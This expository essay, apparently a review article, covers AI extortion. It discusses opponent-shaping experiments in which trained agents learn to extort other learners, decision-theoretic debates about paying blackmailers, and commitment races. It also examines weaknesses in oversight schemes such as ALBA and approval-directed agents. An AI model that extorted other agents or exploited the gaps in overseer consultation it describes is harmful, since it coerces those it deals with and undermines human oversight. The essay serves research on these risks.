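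Garcia Segura and colleagues also gave a naive learner a summary of past play without the longer training horizon, and the summary alone didn't produce shaping. They didn't test why the exploited model failed to discover that defecting would have earned it ten times as much. It may have almost stopped trying defection. If $\varepsilon$ is close to zero, the manipulator rarely has to punish a refusal, and he can stop rewarding compliance without the target finding out that it has a better option.

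The same method can benefit the other player. In the stag hunt, both players do best if they hunt a stag together, but each can safely catch a hare alone. Pairs of naive learners mostly hunted hares and averaged 1.30, whereas a shaper and a naive learner earned about 3.96 each. When the experimenters changed the shaper's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma so that it did best under mutual cooperation, the naive learner earned 2.86 instead of 1.00. Whether a system is worse off when others can shape it therefore depends on the shaper's payoffs.

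These were small models playing games with two possible moves, and they couldn't talk. A larger model might recognize that its opponent was extorting it, or might be better at extortion itself. The attack also requires the target to learn from the interaction. Fixing a model's weights after training limits the attack, although the model may still adapt during a conversation, and the company may train the next version on records of its conversations.

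In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) studied adaptation without any change in weights. They trained small networks, much simpler than language models, against many randomly chosen opponents. To do well, a network had to work out from the first few rounds what sort of opponent it faced and adjust its play. They then froze a trained network's weights and trained a new network against it. The new network learned to extort the frozen one by exploiting how it adapted within a single game.

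This happened with model-free networks and with a model-based design that predicted the next 15 rounds before choosing each move. So Christiano was right, at least in this small setting, that planning with a learned model doesn't prevent extortion. Planning may have reduced the damage, though. Mutual cooperation earned each player 1 point, and the extorter earned about 0.9 from the model-based target, compared with about 1.25 in the model-free version. Weis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model-based target was harder to exploit or the model-free extorter had found a better strategy.

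In all these experiments, the shaper practised extensively against the same type of learner. A real manipulator who had to practise on his target would lose something with every failed attempt and might be noticed. But if he can get a copy of the target, or build something that learns in the same way, he can practise in private, so a system that is easy to predict is also easier to train.

### Who gains in the long run

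Christiano didn't consider implicit extortion an existential risk. He saw it as another form of conflict, which wastes resources that people could use for other problems, including AI alignment. Since every agent can engage in it, he expected it to "wash out in the long run" without changing which agents have the most influence. He also suggested defining alignment narrowly enough that an AI can be aligned and still fall for extortion, just as it can be aligned and lose at chess.

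A commenter doubted that every agent could extort others equally. An extorter has to accept a loss from punishing now to gain compliance later, which seems to require about as much foresight as resisting extortion does. If reinforcement learning systems can't look that far ahead, the commenter asked, who would be extorting them? Christiano's answer included humans, AIs trained to imitate humans, and approval-directed agents whose overseers endorse extortion. An agent like Arthur could punish refusals for months without understanding the benefits, as long as he predicted that Hugh would approve of each punishment.

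The commenter then described two ways extortion might shift influence. If people can build only systems that handle short-term consequences, values that concern the short term may gain influence at the expense of long-term ones. If people can align only short-sighted systems, while unaligned AIs can plan further ahead, influence may shift to the unaligned AIs. The commenter thought it too early to conclude that these problems would cancel out.

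Christiano replied that the first problem was a general one and had little to do with extortion. He accepted the second argument but guessed that the effect would be favourable, because he thought reinforcement learning systems were relatively hard to align and a weakness that made them less competitive would help the alternatives. He considered this effect less important than the direct harm from the additional conflict. He was willing to replace "should wash out" with "doesn't seem to have a big effect."

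The later experiments give some support to both. When two extorters from the experiment by Weis and colleagues trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, although some of the model-free pairs eventually fell back into defection. Two copies of DUOS cooperated in 99.8% of their final rounds. So extortion may indeed give neither agent an advantage when both are equally good at it.

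But the experiments also show that reinforcement learning can produce an extorter if its training rewards results over a long enough period. The shapers of Lu and Garcia Segura were trained on rewards across many of the other player's updates, while the naive learner was trained only on rewards from the current game. The shapers were given no special knowledge of extortion. If developers train most systems on short tasks, whoever trains one over a longer horizon could gain an advantage over the others, and nothing in the experiments suggests this would favour aligned systems.

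## Whether a rational agent gives in

The learning programs in these experiments gave in because they adjusted to recent results without modeling what caused them. An agent that understands it is being blackmailed might do better, depending on its decision theory, the rule it uses to turn beliefs and goals into a choice.

### What changes when you imagine acting differently

Under all the decision theories discussed here, a rational agent maximizes expected utility. It imagines taking each available action, estimates how good the outcome would be on average, and chooses the action with the highest estimate. The theories differ in what else the agent should imagine changing along with its action.

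Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, compare three agents: Eve, who follows evidential decision theory (EDT), Carl, who follows causal decision theory (CDT), and Fiona, who follows functional decision theory (FDT). Let $V$ be the value of the outcome, $x$ what the agent has observed, and $a$ an action. Eve chooses

$$\operatorname*{argmax}_a \; \mathbb{E}(V \mid \text{OBS}=x,\ \text{ACT}=a).$$

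She treats her own action as a piece of news and picks the one she would be happiest to learn she had taken. Carl chooses

$$\operatorname*{argmax}_a \; \mathbb{E}(V \mid do(\text{ACT}=a),\ \text{OBS}=x).$$

The $do$ operator, which comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation, sets the action to $a$ and updates only what the action causes. Carl holds everything else fixed, even things that usually go along with the action. Fiona chooses

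$$\operatorname*{argmax}_a \; \mathbb{E}(V \mid do(\text{FDT}(P,G,x)=a)),$$

where $P$ is her probabilities and $G$ is a graph of what depends on what. She imagines that the decision procedure she is running gives a different answer, and that everything that depends on this answer changes too, including any accurate prediction of her. Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent and her predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one gives 7336 for 6288 + 1048, so will the other, although neither affects the other. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) also treats the three theories as different operations on a graph of the same problem.

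Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a close relative of FDT. It chooses a whole policy $\pi$, which assigns an action to everything the agent might observe:

$$\operatorname*{argmax}_\pi \; \mathbb{E}(V \mid \pi).$$

The expectation is based on the agent's prior, its beliefs before it observes anything. The agent then observes what has happened and does what the policy prescribes for that case. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that also chooses policies, but they think this matters only in some multi-agent problems.

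Eve, Carl and Fiona all make the same choice if an action causes everything that correlates with it. They can disagree when somebody has predicted their choices.

### Mechanical blackmail

A blackmailer has information that would incriminate both herself and her target. She has written a program that will publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless the target wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Once the program is running, she can't stop it, which binds her in the way Schelling described. She is a perfect predictor, and starts the program only if she foresees that the target will pay. The target now learns by letter that the program is running.

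Carl reasons that the program is running regardless of what he does, so he pays $1,000 rather than lose $1,000,000. Eve compares the same two figures and also pays. The blackmailer can foresee that both will pay, so both are safe targets.

Fiona imagines two worlds. In one, her procedure leads her to pay when she gets such a letter. The blackmailer foresees this and starts the program, and Fiona loses 1,000 dollars. In the other, her procedure leads her to refuse. The blackmailer foresees this and never starts the program, so Fiona loses nothing. She therefore refuses, and the blackmailer leaves her alone.

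It is strange that Fiona, holding the letter, would decide what to do by thinking about a world in which no letter came. If the predictor is perfect, the letter never comes, so she never has to decide this way.

Eve and Carl would both give something up for a chance to bind themselves in advance to refusing. But Carl values a commitment only for what it causes, and a commitment can't change a prediction that has already been made. If a blackmailer studied a copy of him last week and has already decided to start the program, he sees no point in binding himself, and he pays. Fiona reasons the same way whether or not the prediction has already been made.

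### A letter about termites

*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) describes a different kind of blackmail. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy but honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. He sends the letter if she has no termites and will pay, or if she has termites and won't pay. The letter explains all this. The problem is called "XOR blackmail," after the logical operation "exclusive or."

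Suppose the letter arrives. If Eve pays, she can infer that her house is sound, and she has lost only 1,000 dollars. If she refuses, she can infer that she has termites, and she has lost 1,000,000 dollars. Paying is much better news, so she pays. Carl knows that paying can't change whether he has termites. Whatever probability he assigns to having them, paying makes him 1,000 dollars poorer, so he refuses.

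Fiona realizes that her answer affects whether the letter comes but not whether she has termites. Let $p$ be the probability of termites. If she would pay, she loses the house with probability $p$, and otherwise gets a letter and pays, for an expected loss of

$$1{,}000{,}000\,p + 1{,}000\,(1-p).$$

If she would refuse, her expected loss is $1{,}000{,}000\,p$, which is always smaller. (Levinstein and Soares also charge the payer 1,000 dollars when she has termites, although no letter would then come. The verdict is the same.)

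For example, suppose one of 100 houses has termites. If all the owners are like Eve, the 99 with sound houses get letters and pay a total of 99,000 dollars. If they are all like Fiona, only the owner with termites gets a letter, and he throws it away. One house has termites in either case. Every payer who gets a letter has a sound house and every refuser who gets one has termites, but this is because the predictor writes to different people in the two cases.

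Defenders of EDT often argue that an agent who knows her own inclinations learns nothing more from her action. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this doesn't help Eve. Even if she knows that she is about to pay, she still thinks that refusing would mean her house has termites.

In an earlier version of the problem, from Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), the target is an AI that trades stocks. It assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who has read its source code sends it a message of the same kind. The AI's expected loss from the scandal is $600,000 whether or not it would pay him, so anything it pays is wasted.

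The letter-writer has no plan to harm anyone, so he isn't making a threat in the sense used so far. But people do worse if he expects them to pay, and by Christiano's test that makes his letter extortion rather than trade. An agent that learned only to refuse threats of harm could still lose money to him.

| | Mechanical blackmail | XOR blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Eve (EDT) | pays | pays |
| Carl (CDT) | pays | refuses |
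| Fiona (FDT) | refuses | refuses |

### When the blackmailer makes mistakes

Real blackmailers don't predict perfectly. Suppose the blackmailer starts the program with probability $a$ against people who would pay and probability $b$ against people who would refuse. A payer's expected loss is $1{,}000a$ dollars and a refuser's is $1{,}000{,}000b$, so refusing is better only if

$$b < \frac{a}{1{,}000}.$$

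In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, the blackmailer always targets payers and targets refusers by mistake 0.09% of the time. A refuser then loses 900 dollars on average and a payer 1,000, so Fiona refuses. She refuses even when she has the letter and knows that she is one of the mistakes, which will cost her 1,000,000. If the error rate were 0.11%, a refuser would lose 1,100 dollars on average and Fiona would pay. (Yudkowsky and Soares give this second figure as 0.011%, but that must be a slip, because refusing would then cost only 110.)

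In the earlier notation, the condition is $b/a < c/h$, where $c/h$ is Ellsberg's critical risk. Bob's critical risk was one in ten, so he does better as a refuser if Alice threatens refusers less than a tenth as often as she threatens payers.

So refusing helps only against threateners who respond to the target's policy. If a blackmailer sends the program to everyone, $a$ and $b$ are equal, and even Fiona pays. When the threatened harm is very large, refusing makes sense only if the blackmailer almost never targets refusers. If the harm were a billion dollars and the demand still 1,000, one refuser targeted by mistake for every million payers targeted would be enough to make refusing the worse policy.

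One might hope that a blackmailer would have to be accurate to stay in business. That depends on how many people refuse. In mechanical blackmail, the blackmailer gains 1,000 dollars from each payer and loses 1,000,000 whenever she starts the program against a refuser. If a fraction $r$ of people are refusers, she makes a profit when

$$b < \frac{a}{1{,}000}\cdot\frac{1-r}{r}.$$

Refusing is safest where it is already common. If half of all people refuse, a blackmailer makes money exactly when her predictions are accurate enough to make refusing better than paying. But if only one person in a hundred refuses, a blackmailer who targets every payer and 5% of refusers still makes money. For every hundred people, she collects 99,000 dollars and loses 50,000 on average. The one refuser also expects to lose 50,000 dollars, when paying would have meant losing only 1,000.

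It also matters how the blackmailer makes her predictions. Levinstein and Soares discuss a predictor who looks only at people's eye colour. If 99% of blue-eyed people act the same way, she may be right about them nearly every time, but her predictions don't depend on how any one of them reasons. An FDT agent treats such a prediction as a fixed fact, as Carl would. If a blackmailer targets everyone at large law firms because lawyers nearly always pay, Fiona the lawyer should pay too, since refusing would have protected her only if the blackmailer had looked at how she decides.

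### The case for paying

Many philosophers think that Fiona is making a mistake. Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and recommended major revisions, published his objections on his blog in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He imagines that you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and that a blackmailer will keep it secret for one dollar. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, and you are certain you will never face a similar situation again. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. You might not have been blackmailed if you were the kind of person who refuses, but you have been, and you can't change that now.

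Schwarz admitted that this wouldn't persuade anyone who disagreed, since neither side can prove its judgment from neutral premises. But he questioned the claim that FDT agents do better. Among people already being blackmailed, those who pay do much better than those who refuse. FDT agents do better only if we also count the blackmail they avoid. He accepted that an engineer who wanted an agent to do well over its whole life should count this, and that purely selfish agents might do better with FDT in a world like ours. He didn't think this showed that refusing is rational once the blackmail letter has come.

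In the comments, a reader objected that a blackmailed FDT agent who refuses is logically impossible if the blackmailer is infallible, and rare if the blackmailer is merely reliable. Schwarz replied that he had meant the second case and agreed that selfish FDT agents often do better on average. He thought it fairer to test a theory on a wide range of decisions without asking how the agent came to face them.

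Another defender of FDT argued that the person holding the letter might not be real. The blackmailer has to predict what the target would do with a letter, so some of the "people" who hold one exist only in that prediction. If you would refuse, you are probably one of them, and your refusal is why the real you never gets a letter. Schwarz reasonably answered that he was sure he was real and that nothing he did could make him hypothetical, but the modelled Helen would say the same.

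Schwarz preferred to change what the agent wants, by giving it the kind of vindictiveness that protects people from implicit extortion. If Carl were proud enough to ruin himself rather than give in, he would refuse under CDT. But this differs from Fiona's reasoning. In mechanical blackmail, Carl would have to value his pride at more than 999,000 dollars, and a larger threat could still overcome it. He would also refuse to pay a blackmailer who targets everyone, even though refusing achieves nothing in that case.

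### Acts and agents

MacAskill (2019) argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that FDT's supporters confuse the question of which action is right with the question of what kind of agent it is best to be. A utilitarian thinks the right action is the one that produces the most wellbeing, but she may produce more by following simple rules, such as almost never lying, than by trying to calculate the consequences each time. CDT and EDT are theories of the right action, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that FDT agents end up richer is about what kind of agent it is good to be.

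MacAskill proposes using causal decision theory to evaluate both the act and the disposition. Paying can then be the right act once the blackmail has begun, even though a disposition to refuse can be the right one to have, because it causes people not to blackmail you. He doesn't find this paradoxical, since the refusal is still irrational but comes from a disposition that it was rational to acquire.

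There is therefore less disagreement about how to build an AI, since both critics accept that a designer may have good reason to build one that refuses. MacAskill only warns that the best decision procedure will be messier than any of these theories and will depend on the AI's environment and computing power. However, his view still implies Carl's answer when the prediction was made last week, because a disposition acquired today can't cause anything in the past.

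MacAskill describes a problem called Bomb to show how far FDT can go wrong. You are the last person in the universe and have to take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death if you take it. The right one is empty, but taking it costs $100. Long ago, a predictor simulated you to predict your choice. She put a bomb in the left box only if she predicted that you would take the right one, and she left a note saying that she had predicted this and placed the bomb. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions.

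FDT tells you to take the left box. If your procedure's answer is "left," the predictor almost certainly foresaw it and put no bomb in the box, and you save 100 dollars. Even if your life were worth a trillion trillion dollars, her error rate would cost you only one dollar on average. But you can see the bomb, so you know that taking the left box will kill you. MacAskill thinks any acceptable theory should satisfy Guaranteed Payoffs, the principle that if you know exactly what each option will get you, you should choose the best one. Fiona violates the same principle when she refuses to pay for a program that she knows is running.

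Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, replied that a decision problem should describe how agents get into it, and that we should judge agents on all the outcomes of that process. Out of a trillion trillion people who would take the left box, all but one save 100 dollars, and MacAskill describes the problem from the point of view of the one who burns.

Demski argues that UDT is best in the sense that it chooses the policy with the highest expected value under the prior. MacAskill objected that this can't be the right standard, because if you used to think you preferred avocado sandwiches but have since discovered that you prefer hummus, you should choose hummus, whatever your prior was. Demski answered that a policy can depend on what you learn. "Take whichever I turn out to like" has a higher expected value under the prior than "always take avocado." So UDT uses new information, but only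 in ways the agent would have endorsed beforehand.

Another commenter thought that a version of Bomb does work as an objection to UDT, at least for humans. Suppose the predictor's simulation also sees a bomb, so you can't tell whether you are real or simulated. If you are selfish, you might reason that a simulation will end as soon as you choose, so your choice matters to you only if you are real, and you should take the right box. UDT can't accommodate this kind of selfishness because it assigns value to whole histories of the world without marking anyone in them as "me," so it makes you care about your copies. The commenter thought that an AI's designers could avoid giving it such selfish values, but that people plausibly have them.

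### What depends on my decision?

Both critics also doubt that FDT is well defined. Fiona has to imagine her procedure giving an answer that it doesn't give, which is like imagining that 6288 + 1048 is something other than 7336. Schwarz points out that mathematicians suppose false things, such as that there is a largest prime, only to derive a contradiction. If anything follows from a contradiction, then supposing that FDT says "pay" implies both that the blackmailer starts the program and that she doesn't. He asks why Fiona couldn't instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who pays, which is false but not impossible.

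MacAskill adds that there may be no fact about which algorithm a physical system is running. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. The two calculators compute the same thing if the sign marks positive numbers there, but different things if it marks negative numbers as it does here. Whether the blackmailer's thinking counts as running Fiona's procedure might likewise depend on how we choose to describe it.

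Yudkowsky and Soares agree that much of this is unsolved. Their formula requires a graph showing what would change if a procedure gave a different answer. They say that working out such graphs from evidence is perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. Mechanical blackmail is easy because the problem specifies what the blackmailer's decision depends on. A real target would have to judge whether a blackmailer had modelled her reasoning or had only noticed that she was a lawyer, and she might believe whichever suited her.

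The same vagueness affects the claim that FDT does best. Schwarz imagines someone who gives bad options to anyone who uses FDT and good ones to everyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such cases by limiting their claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on what the agent does in the problem, not on how she decides. But they admit that they can't define fairness precisely. For example, someone might punish anyone who makes the same choice as a copy of Fiona would. He would be responding only to actions, but Fiona would always lose.

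Schwarz also offers a case without punishment. He imagines deciding whether to have children, which he is sure would make him miserable, and believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So FDT tells him to have children, and he ends up worse off than a CDT agent in his position. A commenter objected that his father must then have had the same reason, and his grandfather, and so on back to an ancestor for whom the story no longer works. Schwarz replied that if the correlation between father and son is only probable, he couldn't see any statistical sense in which FDT agents do better here. FDT's reasoning here is the same reasoning that protects Fiona from blackmail. In both cases, the agent accepts a loss now because of what FDT's answer would have meant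 for something that has already happened.

### A blackmailer with a policy

Fiona's success in mechanical blackmail depends on the assumption that the blackmailer responds to her policy. The blackmailer starts the program only against people who will pay, so Fiona can avoid blackmail by having a policy of refusing. But the blackmailer could also choose a policy, rather than just respond to Fiona's.

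Suppose Alice, who has the button that would destroy all of Bob's money, can be responsive or stubborn. If she is responsive, she threatens Bob only if she predicts that he will pay. If she is stubborn, she threatens him whatever she predicts, and presses the button if he refuses. Bob's policy is either to pay or to refuse. With the same amounts as before, they gain or lose:

| | Bob pays | Bob refuses |
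|---|---|---|
| Alice is responsive | Alice +1,000, Bob −1,000 | Alice 0, Bob 0 |
| Alice is stubborn | Alice +1,000, Bob −1,000 | Alice −500, Bob −10,000 |

If Bob refuses, Alice should be responsive, and if she is responsive, he should refuse. This is an equilibrium because neither can do better by changing policy alone. But if Alice is stubborn, Bob should pay, and if he pays, she has no reason to stop being stubborn, so this is also an equilibrium. Both parties may be perfectly rational in either one, and the table doesn't determine which they end up in.

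UDT doesn't settle whether Bob should pay, because its answer depends on his prior. Let $q$ be the probability that Bob's prior assigns to Alice being stubborn. If he would pay, he loses 1,000 dollars to either kind of Alice. Refusing loses him 10,000 dollars if she is stubborn and nothing if she is responsive, so he should refuse only if $q$ is below one in ten. If he expects mostly stubborn blackmailers, he will pay, and an Alice who knows this has nothing to lose by being stubborn. Eve, Carl and Fiona could then all pay.

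This is the difficulty behind the "no-blackmail equilibrium" that Yudkowsky mentioned in 2013. He admitted that nobody yet knew how to describe one, though researchers were holding workshops in the hope of eventually deriving it. He thought the danger applied both to AIs with a decision theory like FDT and to CDT agents that met others who could make credible commitments.

The main positive result since then is limited to games with a single player, where everything else in the world follows fixed rules. Demski notes that UDT is optimal in a straightforward sense for these games, but that this doesn't cover games with several players, or agents who are uncertain about logical facts such as the output of each other's programs. Mechanical blackmail becomes a single-player game once we fix the blackmailer's rule, but blackmail between two agents who can predict each other involves both several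 players and logical uncertainty. Yudkowsky and Soares also wrote in 2017 that they didn't know whether FDT was the best decision theory, or even what being best would formally mean.

### The race to commit

If there are two equilibria, Alice wants to become stubborn before Bob settles on refusing, and Bob wants to settle first, because whoever commits second has to adapt to the other. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes this as a danger for "consequentialists," meaning agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care whether their options result from someone's past malicious behaviour. Carl is a clear example, because when the letter arrives he doesn't care that the blackmailer created his predicament to profit from it.

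Kokotajlo warned that such agents will want to commit as early as possible, and that committing too early can lead to disaster. In the table, this is the bottom right cell, where Alice and Bob have both committed, and Alice loses $500 and Bob loses $10,000. Neither wanted this, but each committed before learning what the other had done. Kokotajlo thought that people who build powerful AIs and let them modify themselves might be creating the conditions for such a race to commit first.

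When agents influence each other only by prediction, the race to commit depends on which agent fixes its policy without first considering the other's, not on which acts earlier in time. If Bob commits to refusing before he models Alice, her stubbornness can't influence him. But Alice can do the same. Considering the other party before committing lets an agent avoid incompatible commitments, but it also lets the other party exploit that agent.

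*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally argued that a superintelligence could resist this kind of influence by not simulating its opponent until it had committed. In April 2025, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, but still thought the proposal might serve a more modest purpose. If both sides do race and their commitments overlap slightly, it could keep the conflict from escalating into disaster. For example, two agents who had each committed to taking 51% of something might lose a little of it instead of fighting over all of it. This would help Bob less, because he refuses to pay anything and so leaves a stubborn Alice nothing to compromise on.

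Another proposal is to make every commitment provisional for a fixed period. When the period ends, each party confirms or withdraws, and can make that choice depend on what the others choose. Alice and Bob would then see a collision coming while they could still avoid it. The researchers who proposed this acknowledged that it could start new races over the decision to confirm. It also requires both parties to adopt the procedure, and a blackmailer who expects to win the race has little reason to do so.

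Bob might instead choose his decision theory strategically. If he always gives in when Alice can't change her mind, he gives her a reason to make herself unable to change it and to make sure he knows. He could choose a rule that gives her the most when she visibly does her part in an arrangement he considers fair, and less when she doesn't. Her best response would then be to deal fairly by his standard. But if Alice has also chosen her rule strategically, based on a different idea of fairness, they may still end up in conflict.

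Yudkowsky expects that superintelligences would very probably avoid these races. Others are less confident, because an agent can be excellent at solving problems alone, or at cooperating, without being good at avoiding them. An AI might also be caught in a race before it is wise enough to see the danger, or inherit a commitment that its developers made badly. One participant suspected that no simple decision rule like EDT, CDT or UDT would do well among many different agents who learn about each other and modify themselves, and that some ordinary people might do better than the best of these rules.

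## Whether an AI inherits its overseers' weakness to threats

If an AI gives in to a threat only because its overseer would, it has a weakness, but perhaps only one that people already have.

In a 2016 online discussion of the Go match between the program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, a critic suspected that Christiano's newer proposals might still suffer from blackmail. The same critic had also commented on his 2012 formalization. Christiano replied that he had thought of the earlier problem as "mostly psychological." He reasoned that if humans were rational agents, the AI would be roughly as vulnerable to blackmail as its designers, so he attributed the problem to the strange and very long hypothetical in which the old proposal placed a person. The newer designs have no such hypothetical and depend only on how people would behave in the real world.

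Written out in full, the case for the newer designs needs four premises:

1. The people whom the AI predicts are in situations that really arise, so they react to threats as they would in real life.
2. The AI predicts their reactions accurately.
3. The AI does what they would do.
4. The threats that the AI faces are no worse than those that its designers face anyway.

If all four are true, the AI is about as easy to blackmail as its designers. In another discussion, Christiano listed blackmail by future superintelligences among several philosophical surprises that people had run into. He thought such problems had little to do with AI development, since people might handle them about as badly as an AI that defers to people.

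Christiano used rational agents to isolate the effect of strange situations. A rational agent wouldn't panic or wear down, so she would presumably decide in a simulated room as she would at her desk. But Helen, the person in the 2012 formalization, could be easier to blackmail than her designers without being any less rational. She gives in because she may be in a simulation whose owner will torture her. If she cares more about her own pain than anything else, giving in may be the right choice for her. Her designers have much less reason to think they are in such a simulation, so they have much less reason to give in. To choose as they would, Helen has to be rational and care about the same things inside the room as they do outside it.

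### Predicting a person and imagining her

The critic wasn't sure that predicting people was any different from putting them in hypothetical situations. In both cases, somebody works out what a person would do in a situation she isn't in, and her imagined reaction decides what the AI does.

Christiano answered that designers can sample from the situations the AI makes predictions about. If the asset trader's AI predicts how its overseer would react to a threat of arson, the coin flip will sometimes send such a case to her, and she will give her real answer. Designers can't do this when the AI predicts what someone would write after centuries in a simulated room, because they can't put a real person through that. Sampling corrects the AI's mistakes. It also changes what the person should believe, because someone in a situation that real people regularly face has no special reason to suspect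 a simulation.

Consulting the overseer works less well the rarer the situation is. Suppose an AI makes a million decisions a day and consults its overseer on one in 100,000. Suppose also that one decision in a million involves something so surprising, such as evidence of a threat from a distant superintelligence, that it would make her wonder whether she was in a simulation. One such decision comes up every day, but the AI would consult her on one only about once in 270 years. In the meantime, it acts every day on a guess about how she would respond when alarmed, which nobody has ever observed.

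Christiano had raised this problem before the critic identified it as the one they meant. He hoped to solve it by consulting people about surprising cases far more often than if cases were chosen at random. He agreed that the current version of his scheme couldn't be expected to handle it.

### ALBA

The scheme was ALBA, a method for training a series of increasingly capable AIs. A person trains a weak AI. Many copies of this AI working together can do more than one copy alone, so they can oversee the training of a stronger AI. Copies of the stronger AI then oversee the next one, and so on. Each AI follows the judgment of its overseers, and the chain of overseers goes back to a person.

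Christiano had originally worked on designs that limited how improbable the person's situation could be. He conceded that ALBA's recursive structure allows the situation to become arbitrarily improbable, and that he hadn't thought about this explicitly before.

For illustration, suppose that each AI consults its overseer on one question in 100,000 and predicts the answer to the rest. A given question for the first AI then has a 1 in 100,000 chance of reaching the person. A question for the second AI reaches her only if both AIs pass it on, which happens one time in 10 billion, and for the third AI the chance is one in $10^{15}$. (Each consultation may raise many new questions, which makes up for some of this.)

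Suppose the person thinks there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that somebody would simulate her facing this exact question. She should then put the probability that she is simulated at about one in 10 million if the question comes from the first AI, about 1% if it comes from the second, and 99.9% if it comes from the third. So the third AI acts on its prediction of someone who is nearly certain she is in a simulation. Like Helen, she has reason to ask who is running it and what they want from her.

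Yudkowsky criticized the whole approach, including both ALBA and its later form, Iterated Distillation and Amplification, in a summary published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He couldn't see any way to fill in the details that would make everything work at once, because Christiano's answer to one difficulty seemed to make others worse. Blackmail is an example of such a conflict, because adding another AI to the series makes the final system more capable but also makes the person's situation less probable.

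Another critic liked ALBA as a practical proposal but doubted that it makes sense to call an AI "still aligned" once it is more capable than its predecessor. The same doubt applies to threats that only a very capable AI could detect. No person has ever had to respond to such a threat, so it is unclear what the AI's response should be faithful to.

### Getting the overseer right

Even in an ordinary situation, the AI might predict the overseer badly. In a related discussion, one participant argued that a system must do some planning of its own to predict a person who thinks for two weeks, since it has to decide which thoughts are worth pursuing, just as she does. It might work out her goal and then plan towards it using whatever decision theory it has. If the AI would pay a blackmailer to achieve her goal, it could predict that she would pay too, even if she is too proud to. The participant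 thought that a very accurate predictor would be safe, but that one with limited computing power might be accurate enough to be useful and still make dangerous mistakes.

One reply is that for any predictor with a bad decision theory, there is a closely related one that has a better theory and predicts people more accurately. Training will favour the better predictor once it includes examples on which the two disagree. But here those examples are the overseer's real responses to blackmail, and most people are rarely blackmailed. If an overseer receives one serious threat in ten years, the AI has little data to correct its predictions.

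### Whose decision theory the AI follows

Even if Arthur, the approval-directed AI, can predict Hugh's ratings perfectly, he might respond to a threat differently from Hugh. In Oesterheld's analysis, an approval-directed agent contains two decision theories. The overseer uses one to score actions, and the agent uses the other to find the action with the highest expected score.

In Oesterheld's model, Arthur takes an action $a$. Let $H$ be the history of the world, including what influenced Arthur and what he influences, and let $U(H)$ be how good that history is by Hugh's lights. Hugh knows everything that Arthur knows. He also sees the action, may observe something about the world, $o$, and may have some private information, $e$, about how to work out the score. If Hugh follows evidential decision theory (EDT), his score is

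$$\mathbb{E}[U(H) \mid e, a, o],$$

which treats the action as news. If he follows causal decision theory (CDT), it is

$$\mathbb{E}[U(H) \mid e, do(a), o],$$

which counts only what the action causes. Arthur has the same choice. With $R$ standing for the score, he can maximize $\mathbb{E}[R \mid a]$ or $\mathbb{E}[R \mid do(a)]$.

Arthur's behaviour follows his own theory if Hugh scores after seeing the outcome in enough detail that the action gives him no further information about $U(H)$. If Hugh scores only the action, Arthur's behaviour follows Hugh's theory instead.

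When Hugh has seen the outcome, his score is just a report of how well things went. Arthur can't predict that this report will be higher or lower than his own best estimate, because an estimate based on more information equals, on average, an estimate based on less. So maximizing the expected score is the same as maximizing the expected value of $U(H)$, in whichever way Arthur calculates expectations. When Hugh sees only the action, the action influences the score directly, and nothing else connects them. Then

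$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid do(a)] = \mathbb{E}[R \mid a],$$

and both theories give Arthur the same advice, which is to find the action that Hugh marks highest.

The letter about termites shows the difference, because EDT says to pay and CDT says to refuse. Recipients who pay always have sound houses, and those who refuse always have termites. Suppose Arthur manages Hugh's house and a letter arrives:

| Arthur's theory | Hugh's theory | Hugh scores after inspecting the house | Hugh scores only the action |
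|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | EDT | Arthur pays | Arthur pays |
| EDT | CDT | Arthur pays | Arthur refuses |
| CDT | EDT | Arthur refuses | Arthur pays |
| CDT | CDT | Arthur refuses | Arthur refuses |

In the third row, Arthur knows that paying can't affect the termites. If Hugh is going to inspect the house, paying won't change what he finds and only adds 1,000 dollars to the loss, so Arthur refuses. If Hugh sees only whether Arthur paid, he takes payment as proof that the house is sound and puts the loss at 1,000 dollars, but takes refusal as proof of termites and puts the loss at 1,000,000 dollars. In that case, Arthur pays because this causes Hugh to record a better score, even though Arthur doesn't believe it saves the house.

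A Hugh who follows CDT thinks that Arthur should refuse. But when he scores only the action, he too concludes that the house is sound if he hears that Arthur has paid, and that it has termites if he hears that Arthur has refused. If he reports these estimates honestly, his scores will match those of an EDT overseer, and Arthur will learn to pay. To make Arthur refuse, Hugh has to give scores that he believes are inaccurate. Oesterheld thinks Hugh might well prefer to do this, since the purpose of the scores is to get Arthur to choose correctly.

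Christiano considers it crucial that the overseer judge only the action, not its consequences. His approval-directed agents should therefore inherit their overseer's decision theory, as the argument requires. Counterfactual oversight is less clear, because Christiano allowed the human's feedback to arrive long after the decision. If the human has seen the results by then, the AI's own decision theory may determine its choices instead. Oesterheld advises overseers who want to make the decision-theoretic judgments themselves to score actions before learning anything new about the world, although less accurate scores may slow the agent's learning. If an overseer considers both the action and its consequences, the overseer's and the AI's decision theories both have to be correct.

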